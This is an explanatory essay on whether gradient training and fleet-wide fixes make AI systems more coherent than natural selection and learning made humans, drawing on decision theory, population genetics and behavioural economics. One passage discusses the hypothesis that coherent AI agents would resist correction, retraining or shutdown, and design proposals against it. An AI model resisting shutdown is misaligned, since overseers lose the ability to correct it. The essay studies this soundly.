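# Does AI training and deployment punish incoherence more than natural selection did?

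## What is incoherence, and why would anything punish it?

Decision theorists call an agent incoherent when no single stable ranking of outcomes can explain its choices. For example, someone who picks a banana over an apple, a carrot over a banana, and an apple over a carrot is incoherent, because each item loses to another and so none can be ranked first. Psychologists and economists have documented many inconsistencies in human choices, even though humans have undergone a long period of natural selection and each person learns throughout life.

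Researchers disagree about what this implies for AI. Some reason that if selection and learning left people inconsistent, capable AI systems may well stay inconsistent too. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, observed that whatever pushes agents towards consistency has evidently not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She added in a footnote that the inference from humans to machines is not straightforward, since well-designed computers have done things that took humans a similar length of biological and cultural evolution. How strong the human case is as evidence about AI depends on what an agent loses by being inconsistent, and on whether that loss leads to a correction.

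### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots, and will pay a penny for any swap it considers an improvement. It starts with an apple and 100 pennies. A trader offers it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, then an apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent accepts each offer, and ends up with an apple and 97 pennies. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and after 33 rounds the agent has an apple and one penny.

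The fruit and the price come from *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023). Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts because each one fits its preferences, but that together leave it with less of what it values. An agent that ranked the three foods consistently would have refused at least one of the swaps.

The penny can stand for anything the agent would rather keep, such as time. Arbital's introductory essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* repeats computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time in taxis, even if nobody is trying to cheat them.

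### The four axioms

A cycle is only one way to be incoherent. The standard definition of coherence uses four axioms about preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. It never finds them simply incomparable.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The fruit trader breaks this axiom.
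- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C once the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B once the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

People reliably violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, where many reverse their preference between two lotteries when an outcome common to both changes.

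Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Expected utility is calculated much like the expected value of a bet. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility replaces the pounds with numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, and the objective chances with the agent's degrees of belief. The agent need not have any such numbers in its head, because the theorem is only about behaviour.

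### Three meanings of the word

Writers on AI use "incoherence" for at least three different things, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about another. One is having cyclic or unstable preferences, like the fruit trader's. Another is run-to-run variation, which arises because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers. A model that picks the banana in eight runs out of ten may have a stable ranking and vary only because of this randomness. Another model might go round the fruit cycle the same way every time, so that its preferences are cyclic but don't vary between runs.

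Conflicting drives are a different case. Grace describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the quarrelling couple to settle the matter eventually and drive off. Inner conflict can also make choices unstable, because different drives may win at different times. Grace's example is a company that goes through three chief executives with different views of everything and wastes much of its effort on reversing policies.

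Below, unqualified "incoherence" means cyclic or unstable preferences. Specifying this matters because measurements of language models do not all test for the same kind of incoherence.

### A pressure and its limits

Grace wrote her essay in reply to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that coherence places no limit on behaviour. For any behaviour, even a creature twitching on the ground, one can write down a utility function that scores exactly that behaviour highest, and the creature maximises that function perfectly. So on Shah's argument, we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do from knowing that it is coherent.

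Grace accepts that a coherent agent could logically behave in any way, but thinks what matters is which behaviours become more likely. She also holds that coherence depends on what happens inside the agent. Her example is an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes $1 off for evening-only access. It ends up paying $6 for a membership whose extra classes nobody can attend. An onlooker could invent a preference that explains these choices. But if the program in fact wants both a good membership and to save its user money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is giving away money that it values, and someone has a reason to change it.

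Grace calls that reason a force for coherence. It can work in three ways: the agent may reform its own preferences, the process that builds the agent may favour consistency, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She develops only the first in detail. The second looks more important for current language models, because developers do most of the shaping before release and a deployed model does not ordinarily rewrite its own weights.

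None of the routes guarantees that an agent will become coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, lists four conditions for an agent to do so without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a logical relation among preferences it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth its attention, and it must be able to change its preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, when it could equally conclude that losing the money was fine because every trade that led there was an improvement. On this account, the pressure toward coherence may often be too weak to make a difference.

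The condition about motive raises a question that Grace leaves open: does an incoherent agent, judging by its own preferences, have more reason to become more coherent than less? Someone who is indifferent between a coffee and £3, and also between a coffee and £4, by implication values £3 as much as £4. An extra pound is then worth nothing to them, and neither is anything a pound can buy. Judged by those preferences, almost any reform is as good as any other. Grace guesses that in practice such creatures often do want to become more consistent, but that is an observation about how they are built and does not follow from the money pump.

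The puzzle is much weaker when an AI system spends someone else's money. If an owner would refuse to spend $13 on a red ball, but the owner's AI system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better. The owner has a clear reason to change the system, however the system evaluates the purchase.

### Would work on competence remove it?

The claim that developers will remove incoherence is part of a larger argument that Bales presents in order to reject. It is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and it has three premises.

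- Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms can end up, through a series of trades it accepts, with a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps people to predict what it will do.

He thinks the argument from exploitability fails for continuity because nobody has found a money pump for it. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to escape a 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% risk. That may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. The fruit trader, whose preferences form a cycle, can still be exploited.

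The model is not informative either, for much the same reason that Shah gave. The fruit trader might want a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, in which case three pennies was a fair price for the trades. Bales concludes that the model predicts nothing until one adds assumptions about what the agent could plausibly want. Anyone who measures incoherence in people or machines must also make such an assumption, because the trades form a cycle only if the apple at the end counts as the same outcome as the apple at the start.

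Avoidance is the premise that bears on AI training. The case for it is that developers put great effort into making systems competent, keep the capable ones and drop the rest, and increasingly use AI to help. Giving away resources for nothing is a form of incompetence, so this effort should remove it.

Bales begins his reply with institutions that face strong competition yet remain exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though each member is consistent. Democracies can do something similar as governments change. Bales calls these points "handwavey". They show that institutions can survive competition while using a procedure that can produce cycles, but not how often boards actually follow a cycle and lose by it. He also cites evidence that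 many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent.

His weightier argument compares the benefits of coherence with the effort it takes. An agent gains nothing from being immune to a money pump that nobody will ever operate. To operate one, an adversary must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the goods to trade. Such an adversary has other methods, such as fraud or better information, that also work against perfectly coherent agents. The effort spent on consistency could instead go into better reasoning about finance, for example. Full expected-utility maximisation is also computationally intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail.

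Bales adds a stranger problem, which arises if AI systems come to train their successors. Suppose the trainer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It will then spend resources on getting A instead of C. Because the trainer prefers C to A, it regards this as using resources to make things worse.

A weaker claim survives, which is that effort put into competence should push AI systems towards being unexploitable, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to Grace's position, and it is more useful than the original premise because it indicates where to look for pressure against incoherence. A preference cycle among fruits that no one ever trades may last indefinitely. But if a cycle makes a coding agent undo and redo its own work, developers have both the evidence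 and the motive to remove it, because it wastes time on tasks they score.

### Incomplete preferences

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denied this. Thornley went through the theorems often cited as proof that any agent which does not maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Thornley found that none of them proves this. The theorem about the four axioms, for instance, contains nothing about losses.

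He mainly challenges completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent can instead have a preferential gap, where it has no preference but isn't indifferent either. Slightly improving one option reveals the difference. Someone indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but someone torn between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo may remain just as torn after the Oslo employer adds £50 a year.

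An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being exploited through them. Call the Oslo job with the extra £50 A, the same job without it A-minus, and the Lisbon job B. The agent might swap A for B, since it does not prefer A to B, and then swap B for A-minus, losing £50 a year for nothing. But its preferences allow these swaps without requiring them. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy refuses A-minus, cannot be exploited by any pump of this kind, and never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer.

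The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book on money pumps Thornley was criticising, objected that the agent has no reason at the second step to care about an option that is no longer available. Thornley was willing to grant this, but replied that he was predicting what advanced systems might do, and that whether rationality requires it is a separate question. Shah objected to the title because there is a theorem, with completeness among its assumptions, that an agent which avoids dominated strategies can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley agreed with that statement, so they disagree mostly over wording, and completeness is the assumption that needs defending.

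*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and a co-author, is the main reply, and it reverses a view Wentworth had published four years earlier. It models an agent with gaps in its preferences as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, the only net effect is that they sometimes eat pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. Without the contract they miss this gain, even though nobody is exploiting them, so an agent in their position has an incentive to fill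 in its gaps.

The reply depends on treating an agent with preference gaps as two parties with complete preferences, who can bargain. But an agent that has a gap because it never worked out the comparison has nobody to bargain with. David Johnston, who commented on Thornley's post, suggested that closing some gaps might take a hundred times as much thought, while closing them arbitrarily could create cycles. The original authors also list unresolved issues, including that the two parties need similar beliefs about which offers will come. So it remains unsettled whether anything penalises incompleteness. Strict cycles are different, because Thornley accepts that a money pump works against them.

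### Who would run the pump?

Another commenter on Thornley's post, Michael St Jules, asked who or what would money-pump a superintelligence. Most of the published examples look contrived and need an adversary. Financial markets might supply one, but an agent could learn to be careful in markets and stay careless elsewhere. He conceded that cyclic preferences might do harm without an adversary, as the taxi rides are meant to illustrate. Bales also grants this, but thinks it justifies immunity only to losses that are likely to arise naturally.

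Lauro Langosco replied to St Jules that the usual prediction was that AI systems would be coherent enough in practice that people could not count on incoherence to shut them down, not that they would be perfectly coherent. For present-day systems, training may also play the trader's role. It scores a model on a vast number of tasks, and where a cycle lowers the score, the developer sees a real loss even though no one is swindling the model.

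Langosco's remark matters for corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Some researchers hold that a coherent agent with goals of its own will tend to resist all three, because an agent that is switched off or given new goals can no longer pursue the old ones. If so, lasting incoherence might seem helpful, since an agent with conflicting goals may not resist very effectively. Thornley proposes that designers deliberately give a system incomplete preferences to make the shutdown problem tractable, though whether training can reward such gaps is a question for experiment. *Why Not Subagents?* counters that if agents have an incentive to complete their preferences, the safety property may not last unless someone finds a way round the argument. Both hopes depend on how strongly AI systems are pushed towards coherence,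 and people who cite the human case are in effect claiming that the push is weak.

### Two proposed differences

Grace's footnote on human evolution contains a further remark: the force for coherence depends on the cost of reform, and that cost depends on the machinery available for it. Two differences between AI systems and humans concern exactly this machinery. Put as claims that evidence could support or undermine, they are:

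1. Gradient training corrects a model in finer detail than natural selection corrects a genome. Gradient training adjusts every parameter of a model slightly, in the direction that lowers a measured error or raises a reward. Natural selection acts only on fitness, an organism's expected reproductive success. If the claim is right and incoherence lowers the training score, training should remove inconsistencies that selection would have left alone.

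2. Developers can find and fix a flaw that all copies of an AI system share. Copies run on the same weights, so an inconsistency in one is likely to recur in the others, where users and adversaries can run into it repeatedly. A developer can then change every copy at once, which nobody can do for a human population. If the claim is right, deployed systems should become more coherent from one round of fixes to the next.

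## How strongly could natural selection act against incoherent choices?

Natural selection could act against incoherence only through its effect on how many descendants people left. A forager might prefer the river camp to the hill camp, the forest camp to the river camp, and the hill camp to the forest camp, and walk for a day each time she moves to one she likes better. The walking wastes time and energy, like the taxi rides in Omohundro's example, but that waste is only loosely related to how many descendants she leaves.

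The number of her children who survive depends on every decision in her life, good and bad, and not only on her wasted days. It also depends on luck, since one fever or dry summer may matter more than all her walking. Each child receives a random half of her genes, and the genes that influenced her choice of camp probably influence other traits too, such as memory or caution. If she leaves two children instead of three, the number doesn't show which decision or gene was responsible.

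Computer scientists use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of tracing a result back to its cause. Natural selection does this only by averaging. A gene spreads if its carriers, over many lifetimes and in many different circumstances, have more children than other people. So the question is how far incoherent choices must lower the average number of children before the effect outweighs chance.

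### One helpful gene

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional difference in expected surviving offspring between carriers of a gene variant and non-carriers. Suppose a mutation makes people slightly less prone to circular choices and has an s of 0.001, so carriers have 0.1% more surviving children on average. If non-carriers average two, that is one extra child for every 500 carriers.

Genetic drift is random change in how common a variant is. It is stronger in small populations, for the same reason that small samples vary more than large ones. Biologists measure it with the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would drift as much as the real one. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, puts the breeding population of early *Homo sapiens* at about 10,000.

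As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection when s is below 1/(2Ne). With an Ne of 10,000, that threshold is 0.00005, and the helpful mutation's s is 20 times as large. Even so, chance has the larger effect in a single generation. If half of all copies of the gene are the helpful variant, a formula in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) implies that chance will typically move its share by about 0.35 percentage points in a generation, while selection adds only 0.025 points. But selection always pushes the share up, while chance pushes it down as often as up, so after about 200 generations their accumulated effects are typically the same size.

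Luck matters most when a mutation is new and only one person carries it. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane showed that its chance of surviving in the long run is roughly 2s, which here is 0.2%, so about 998 of every 1,000 such mutations disappear. Charlesworth notes that even a mutation with a 10% advantage has about an 80% chance of being lost, and a third of such mutations vanish in the first generation. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (2026) finds that the 2s rule holds across several models of how populations grow and shrink, provided the population is much larger than 1/s, which is 1,000 people in this example. More random variation in family size lowers the chance of survival further. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) analyses models in which that chance is 2s divided by the variance in the number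 of offspring, so doubling the variance halves the chance.

If the mutation does spread, a formula that allows for drift, from Stephan (2025), *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, gives a time of between 7,400 and 12,000 generations with these numbers, depending on whether s is the advantage of one copy of the gene or two. A formula that ignores drift, (2/s)ln(2N), gives about 20,000 generations, or half a million years at 25 years a generation, which is probably too long. Drift shortens the time because the few mutations that survive have usually spread quickly by chance early on.

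Neither figure includes the wait for a mutation that succeeds. If a suitable mutation arose somewhere in the population every 100 generations, and one in 500 survived, the average wait would be 50,000 generations. At that rate, a 0.1% fitness disadvantage could easily have persisted through a few hundred thousand years of human evolution.

However, human evolution may rarely have worked this way. When a single beneficial variant sweeps through a population, it should spread quickly, so beneficial variants should be younger than neutral ones that are equally common. *Analyses of allele age and fitness impact reveal human beneficial alleles* (Pivirotto, Platt and colleagues, 2023) estimated the ages of large numbers of variants and found that beneficial ones were older on average than neutral ones of the same frequency. This points to balancing selection, which keeps several variants in the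 population at once. *Inferring demographic and selective histories from population genomic data* (2025) found that a model with no beneficial mutations could fit the human data it examined, although a model with a modest number of them would fit too.

### Many genes at once

Most complex human traits depend on a great many gene variants, each with a small effect. Selection on such a trait does not have to wait for a new mutation, because the population already contains people who are more and less consistent than average. The breeder's equation describes what happens:

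R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the parents' average on the trait and the whole population's average, with each parent weighted by their number of children. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait between people that comes from the added-up effects of their genes. R is the change in the population's average over one generation.

Suppose that people who are one standard deviation more consistent than average have 1% more children. The selection differential, S, is then 0.01 standard deviations. If heritability, h², is 0.2, average consistency rises by 0.002 standard deviations per generation, so rising by one standard deviation takes 500 generations, or about 12,500 years. The average person would then be more consistent than 84% of people are today.

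In this example, if family sizes otherwise varied at random around an average of two, differences in consistency would account for only about 0.02% of the variation. Nobody studying a single village would notice this effect, yet the trait changes substantially in a period that is short by the standards of human evolution.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller advantages, and adds how far drift alone would typically move the average in the same time. (The variance of that random movement, in squared standard deviations, is h² times the number of generations divided by Ne.)

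| Extra children per standard deviation of consistency | Generations to shift the average by one standard deviation | Years | Typical shift from drift alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 12,500 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 125,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 1.25 million | 1.0 |

At a reproductive advantage of 0.01%, or one extra child for every 5,000 people, random drift changes a trait as much as selection does. Near that level, selection is too weak to shape the trait reliably. Above it, selection on many genes should have had an effect within the lifetime of our species.

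This holds even if the effect of each gene is weaker than drift. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a better and a worse version. The better version gave an advantage of 1%, which is too small for selection to reliably control a single gene in a population of that size. Selection changed the odds at each gene only a little. Going by the published figures, the better version was present about two-thirds of the time instead of half. But together these small biases moved the trait far outside the range that chance would have produced.

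The calculation with the breeder's equation assumes that heritability and the advantage of consistency stay constant for hundreds or thousands of generations. It also ignores other traits affected by the same genes. For example, if the genes that make people more consistent also make them slower to decide, selection against slowness could cancel the gain in consistency.

### Do people inherit their biases?

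The heritability of 0.2 was an assumption, which twin studies can help check. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must be due to genes. Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, explain the simplest way to calculate heritability, which is to double the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If a bias correlates at 0.35 between identical twins and at 0.20 between fraternal twins, its heritability is 2 × (0.35 − 0.20), or 0.3.

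Cronqvist and Siegel (2014), in *The genetics of investment biases*, applied the method to Swedish investors. They studied habits such as failing to diversify, trading too often, and the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Genetic differences explained up to 45% of the variation that remained after they accounted for investors' observable characteristics. *Nature v. Nurture*, an account of the research published by the Foster School of Business at Siegel's university, gives the range as 26% to 45% and the sample as more than 15,000 pairs of twins. Heritabilities in that range would reduce the 500 generations in the example above to between about 220 and 385.

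However, more than half of the variation came from experiences particular to one individual rather than genes, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2014), an association of investment professionals. Cronqvist and Siegel also found that working in finance weakened the genetic predispositions, which suggests that people can partly unlearn such habits.

Researchers have also surveyed more than 11,000 Swedish twins about other anomalies. Loss aversion, a bias towards default options and the conjunction fallacy were all moderately heritable, and the twins' shared surroundings explained little of the variation. None of these is a preference cycle. The conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, is an error about probability, and a badly diversified portfolio might reflect ignorance rather than inconsistency. So the twin studies show that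 genes influence departures from textbook rationality, but they do not directly measure the heritability of incoherence.

Heritability estimates also depend heavily on the method. Kettlewell and colleagues pooled earlier studies of risk aversion and found that genes explained 25% of the variation, while their own experiment put the figure at 36 to 48%. They argue that earlier estimates were too low because random error in people's answers looks like the effect of individual experience. They also studied time preferences, which include present bias, an extra weight on immediate rewards. Present bias can make people abandon their own plans, so it is closer to incoherence than risk aversion is. In their preferred model, genes explained none of the variation in time preferences. If heritability is zero, the breeder's equation predicts no change from selection.

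Heritability is also limited as evidence about humans because it measures only differences between people. Genes can produce a trait without explaining any of the variation in it if everyone carries the same ones. If all humans share an inconsistency to the same degree, twin studies cannot detect its genetic basis, and selection has no variation to act on. Correcting it would then require a new mutation, and the single-gene calculation, which gives much slower change, would apply.

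### How much can selection improve at once?

Selection for consistency competes with selection for disease resistance, strength and everything else that affects how many children people have. Several researchers have tried to calculate the total improvement, measured in bits, that selection can deliver. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. In Worden's example, a species whose members all have blue eyes carries one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half brown.

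Worden first argued for the simplest form of the coarse-signal view in 1995, claiming that if each couple has N offspring on average, selection cannot add more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. The limit is one bit with four offspring and three bits with 16, of whom two survive to breed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the idea in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which put the limit for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, divided among all the variants under selection in the whole population.

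On that view, natural selection could add very little information to make choices more consistent. Worden suggests, for illustration, that the brain's share of the information added by selection might be a tenth of a bit per generation. Over 20,000 generations, that comes to 2,000 bits for all improvements to the brain, about as much information as 250 characters of plain text.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer. He modelled a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, in which fitness is the number of good bits. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the bits, so children differ in fitness by on the order of √G. If the less fit half die each generation, average fitness rises by a similar amount. For a genome carrying 100 million bits of information, the gain would be up to 10,000 bits per generation.

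Worden replies that fitness is not a sum of separate contributions. Many biological functions depend on a chain of chemical reactions, and if one enzyme in the chain fails, good versions of the others cannot make up for it. He thinks the same is true of brains, where cells must connect to the right cells for a circuit to work. This is a strong objection to the idea that selection could assemble a new organ at MacKay's speed, but it is weaker for a trait that already exists and varies by degrees, which is what the breeder's equation describes.

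Hledík and colleagues explain much of the disagreement. They define information as the difference between what a population becomes under selection and what it would have become by chance, and they prove a limit that can be higher than Worden's by a factor of the population size. A population can reach this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. If selection is so strong that only carriers of a new variant can breed, the variant takes over in one generation, but the population loses an enormous number of potential offspring for one change. Weak selection on many genes adds far more information for the same total difference in family sizes.

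For a population the size of early humanity, they calculate that a modest amount of selection could in theory add 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. That is 600 bits per generation, whereas the older reasoning would allow about 0.03 for the same selection. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. But their result means that we can't assume selection was limited to one bit per generation.

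Which limit applies to incoherence depends on how evolution would correct it. If people become more consistent through many small changes, such as slightly better memory for past choices, the generous limit applies. If consistency needs a new mechanism whose parts are useless separately, progress could be as slow as Worden says.

### Too coarse, or too cheap?

Incoherence could therefore have survived for two reasons, which have opposite implications for AI. It may have reduced the number of children our ancestors had, but by too little for selection to have much effect against the random variation in who reproduced. A finer signal, such as the separate correction that gradient training gives to each parameter of a model, should then remove it. Or it may have done no harm on balance, because the situations that expose it hardly ever arose or because the habits that produce it were useful.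 For example, a shortcut that occasionally sends a forager in a circle may still benefit her if it saves her an hour's thought every day. Selection would then have had nothing to correct, and a finer signal may not remove the same kind of flaw from AI.

Natural selection probably had enough time to reduce heritable incoherence that came up often and did real harm. If people differed genetically in how consistent they were, and each standard deviation of consistency led to even 0.1% more children, selection could have raised the average noticeably within about 125,000 years. Much of this selection pressure is also far older than humanity. Worden estimates that animals with brains have gone through about 100 million generations, and an animal that wastes energy by circling between feeding sites is worse off whether or not it has language or money. If a harmful, heritable flaw lasted through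 all of this, it probably brought some benefit that offset the harm.

The coarse-signal explanation remains plausible for flaws that reduced fitness by less than about 0.01%, that everyone shared, or that needed several changes to fix, none of which would help without the others. It may also explain mistakes in judgements that only humans make, since selection has had much less time to act on those.

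Calculations like these cannot distinguish a flaw that was useful from one that never mattered. Investment biases may be an example of the latter, because foragers did not own shares. Such a flaw could still matter a great deal for an AI system whose training tasks include managing money, and training could then remove it even though natural selection did not. A flaw that persists because it saves effort is more likely to recur in an AI system, if the shortcut behind it saves effort for a machine as well.

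## Why did learning within a human lifetime not remove incoherence?

The forager who keeps walking between camps may notice after a few tiring rounds that she has ended up where she started, and stay put. People correct many mistakes like this within days, without needing natural selection to remove them.

Throughout life, people get much finer correction than natural selection provides, yet their choices are still inconsistent. This is a serious objection to the contrast between evolution and gradient training. Selection's coarse signal might explain the inconsistency if selection alone had shaped human choices. Anyone who expects precise feedback to make AI systems coherent has to explain why it didn't do so for humans.

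### Reward prediction errors

A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach a dead end until many steps later, and must then work out which turn was the mistake. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, call this the temporal credit assignment problem. One solution is temporal difference learning, in which the learner estimates how much reward to expect from each situation and corrects the estimate at every step, without waiting for the end. The size of the correction depends on the reward prediction error:

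δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the learner expected from the situation it has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, and V(s') is the reward it expects from the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things went better than expected, and the learner raises V(s) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a forager walks from a fork in the path to a stream, and then to a tree where she finds fruit worth 10. At first she expects no reward anywhere. The discount factor γ is 1, and she corrects each estimate by half the error.

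1. On the first trip the only surprise is the fruit. At the tree, δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so V(tree) rises to 5.
2. On the second trip, reaching the tree is already good news. Moving there from the stream gives δ = 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, so V(stream) rises to 2.5. The fruit then gives δ = 10 − 5 = 5, and V(tree) rises to 7.5.
3. On the third trip, moving from the fork to the stream gives δ = 0 + 2.5 − 0 = 2.5, so V(fork) rises to 1.25. By the end of the trip V(stream) is 5 and V(tree) is 8.75.

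If she keeps going, all three estimates approach 10 and the errors approach zero. She has then learned to credit the turn at the fork for the fruit, even though the fruit comes two steps later.

Brains seem to use a signal of this kind. Schultz and colleagues drew on recordings from single dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a light came on to get fruit juice. Before training, most of these neurons fired in a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. This matches δ, which is positive for an unexpected reward, zero for an expected one and negative when an expected reward is missing.

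The signal is also sensitive to timing. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, a late reward produces a dip at the expected time and a burst when it arrives. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the prediction error hypothesis one of the most influential in neuroscience, though "not without controversy".

A learner that stored one number for each option and always chose the option with the higher number could not prefer the fruits in a cycle, because numbers always form a ranking. If people learn in roughly this way, their incoherence must have some other source. There is experimental evidence for two possible sources. People may rarely get feedback on the preferences in question, or the number a person stores for an option may depend on more than the option itself.

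### Money pumps in the laboratory

When offered a choice between bets such as an 80% chance of £10 and a 20% chance of £45, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this preference reversal, and it exposes people to a money pump. Suppose a woman values the safe bet at £7 and the long shot at £9. A trader can sell her the long shot for £9, swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for £7, leaving her £2 poorer with neither bet.

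In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) made participants carry out cycles of trades that lost them money whenever their choices and prices conflicted. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report that participants who repeated the same tasks quickly learned to give answers that no one could exploit, and that the improvement carried over to new pairs of bets.

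Loomes and colleagues describe later experiments in which this learning carried over even further. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren used people's inconsistent choices between bets to take money from them, then asked them about hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, declined there too. Cherry and Shogren found that explaining this kind of exploitation with made-up examples also reduced reversals, even though nobody lost real money. But people mainly learned to put a lower price on long shots, and they also became less keen on low-probability lotteries in other settings. That closes the gap between price and choice for this type of bet, but it may not make people more consistent about other things.

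Loomes and colleagues doubt that these results explain much about everyday life. In the laboratory, the loss follows the mistake within minutes. Outside the laboratory, usually only con artists run such an obvious money pump, and most people avoid them by ignoring unsolicited offers, which doesn't require consistent preferences.

### Experienced traders

Markets are a more natural test. If an experimenter randomly gives half of a group mugs and the other half chocolate bars, about half of the people should get the item they like less and want to swap. In practice, fewer do. This tendency to favour what one owns is called the endowment effect. Someone who would keep whichever item they were given has no single ranking of the two.

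*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) studied people in two working marketplaces, one of them for sports cards, and found that the endowment effect faded as trading experience increased. Those who showed no significant effect made six or more trades a month, typically over several years. Consistent people might be more likely to become traders, so List also ran an experiment to test whether experience itself reduced the effect, and concluded that it played a significant role. He also found that the results extended beyond the two marketplaces.

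In other studies, researchers assigned the market experience themselves. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies? The Case of Exogenous Market Experience*, found that such experience could remove the gap between what people will pay for an item and what they will accept to sell it. List and Millimet, in *The Market*, used data from more than 800 people who took a test of consistent choice. Between two rounds of the test, they induced a random subset to trade sports memorabilia. They found evidence that market experience made people's preferences more consistent, even though the test was separate from the market.

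So learning can remove an inconsistency, but it may take a lot of practice, which is how Engelmann and Hollard (2010) interpret List's original result in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*. Some inconsistencies persist despite practice. Loomes and colleagues cite another of List's studies, in which professional sports-card dealers still valued a bundle less after someone had added to it (a "more is less" effect). They also cite work by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which arbitrary numbers continued to influence people's valuations in repeated markets.

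One reason is that a market punishes only some errors. Suppose a mug is worth £5 to a woman, but she bids £8 for it in an auction where all successful bidders pay the same market price. If the price is £6, she overpays by £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £10 she buys nothing, and if it is £4 she gets a bargain, so in both cases her mistaken bid costs her nothing and she has no reason to change it.

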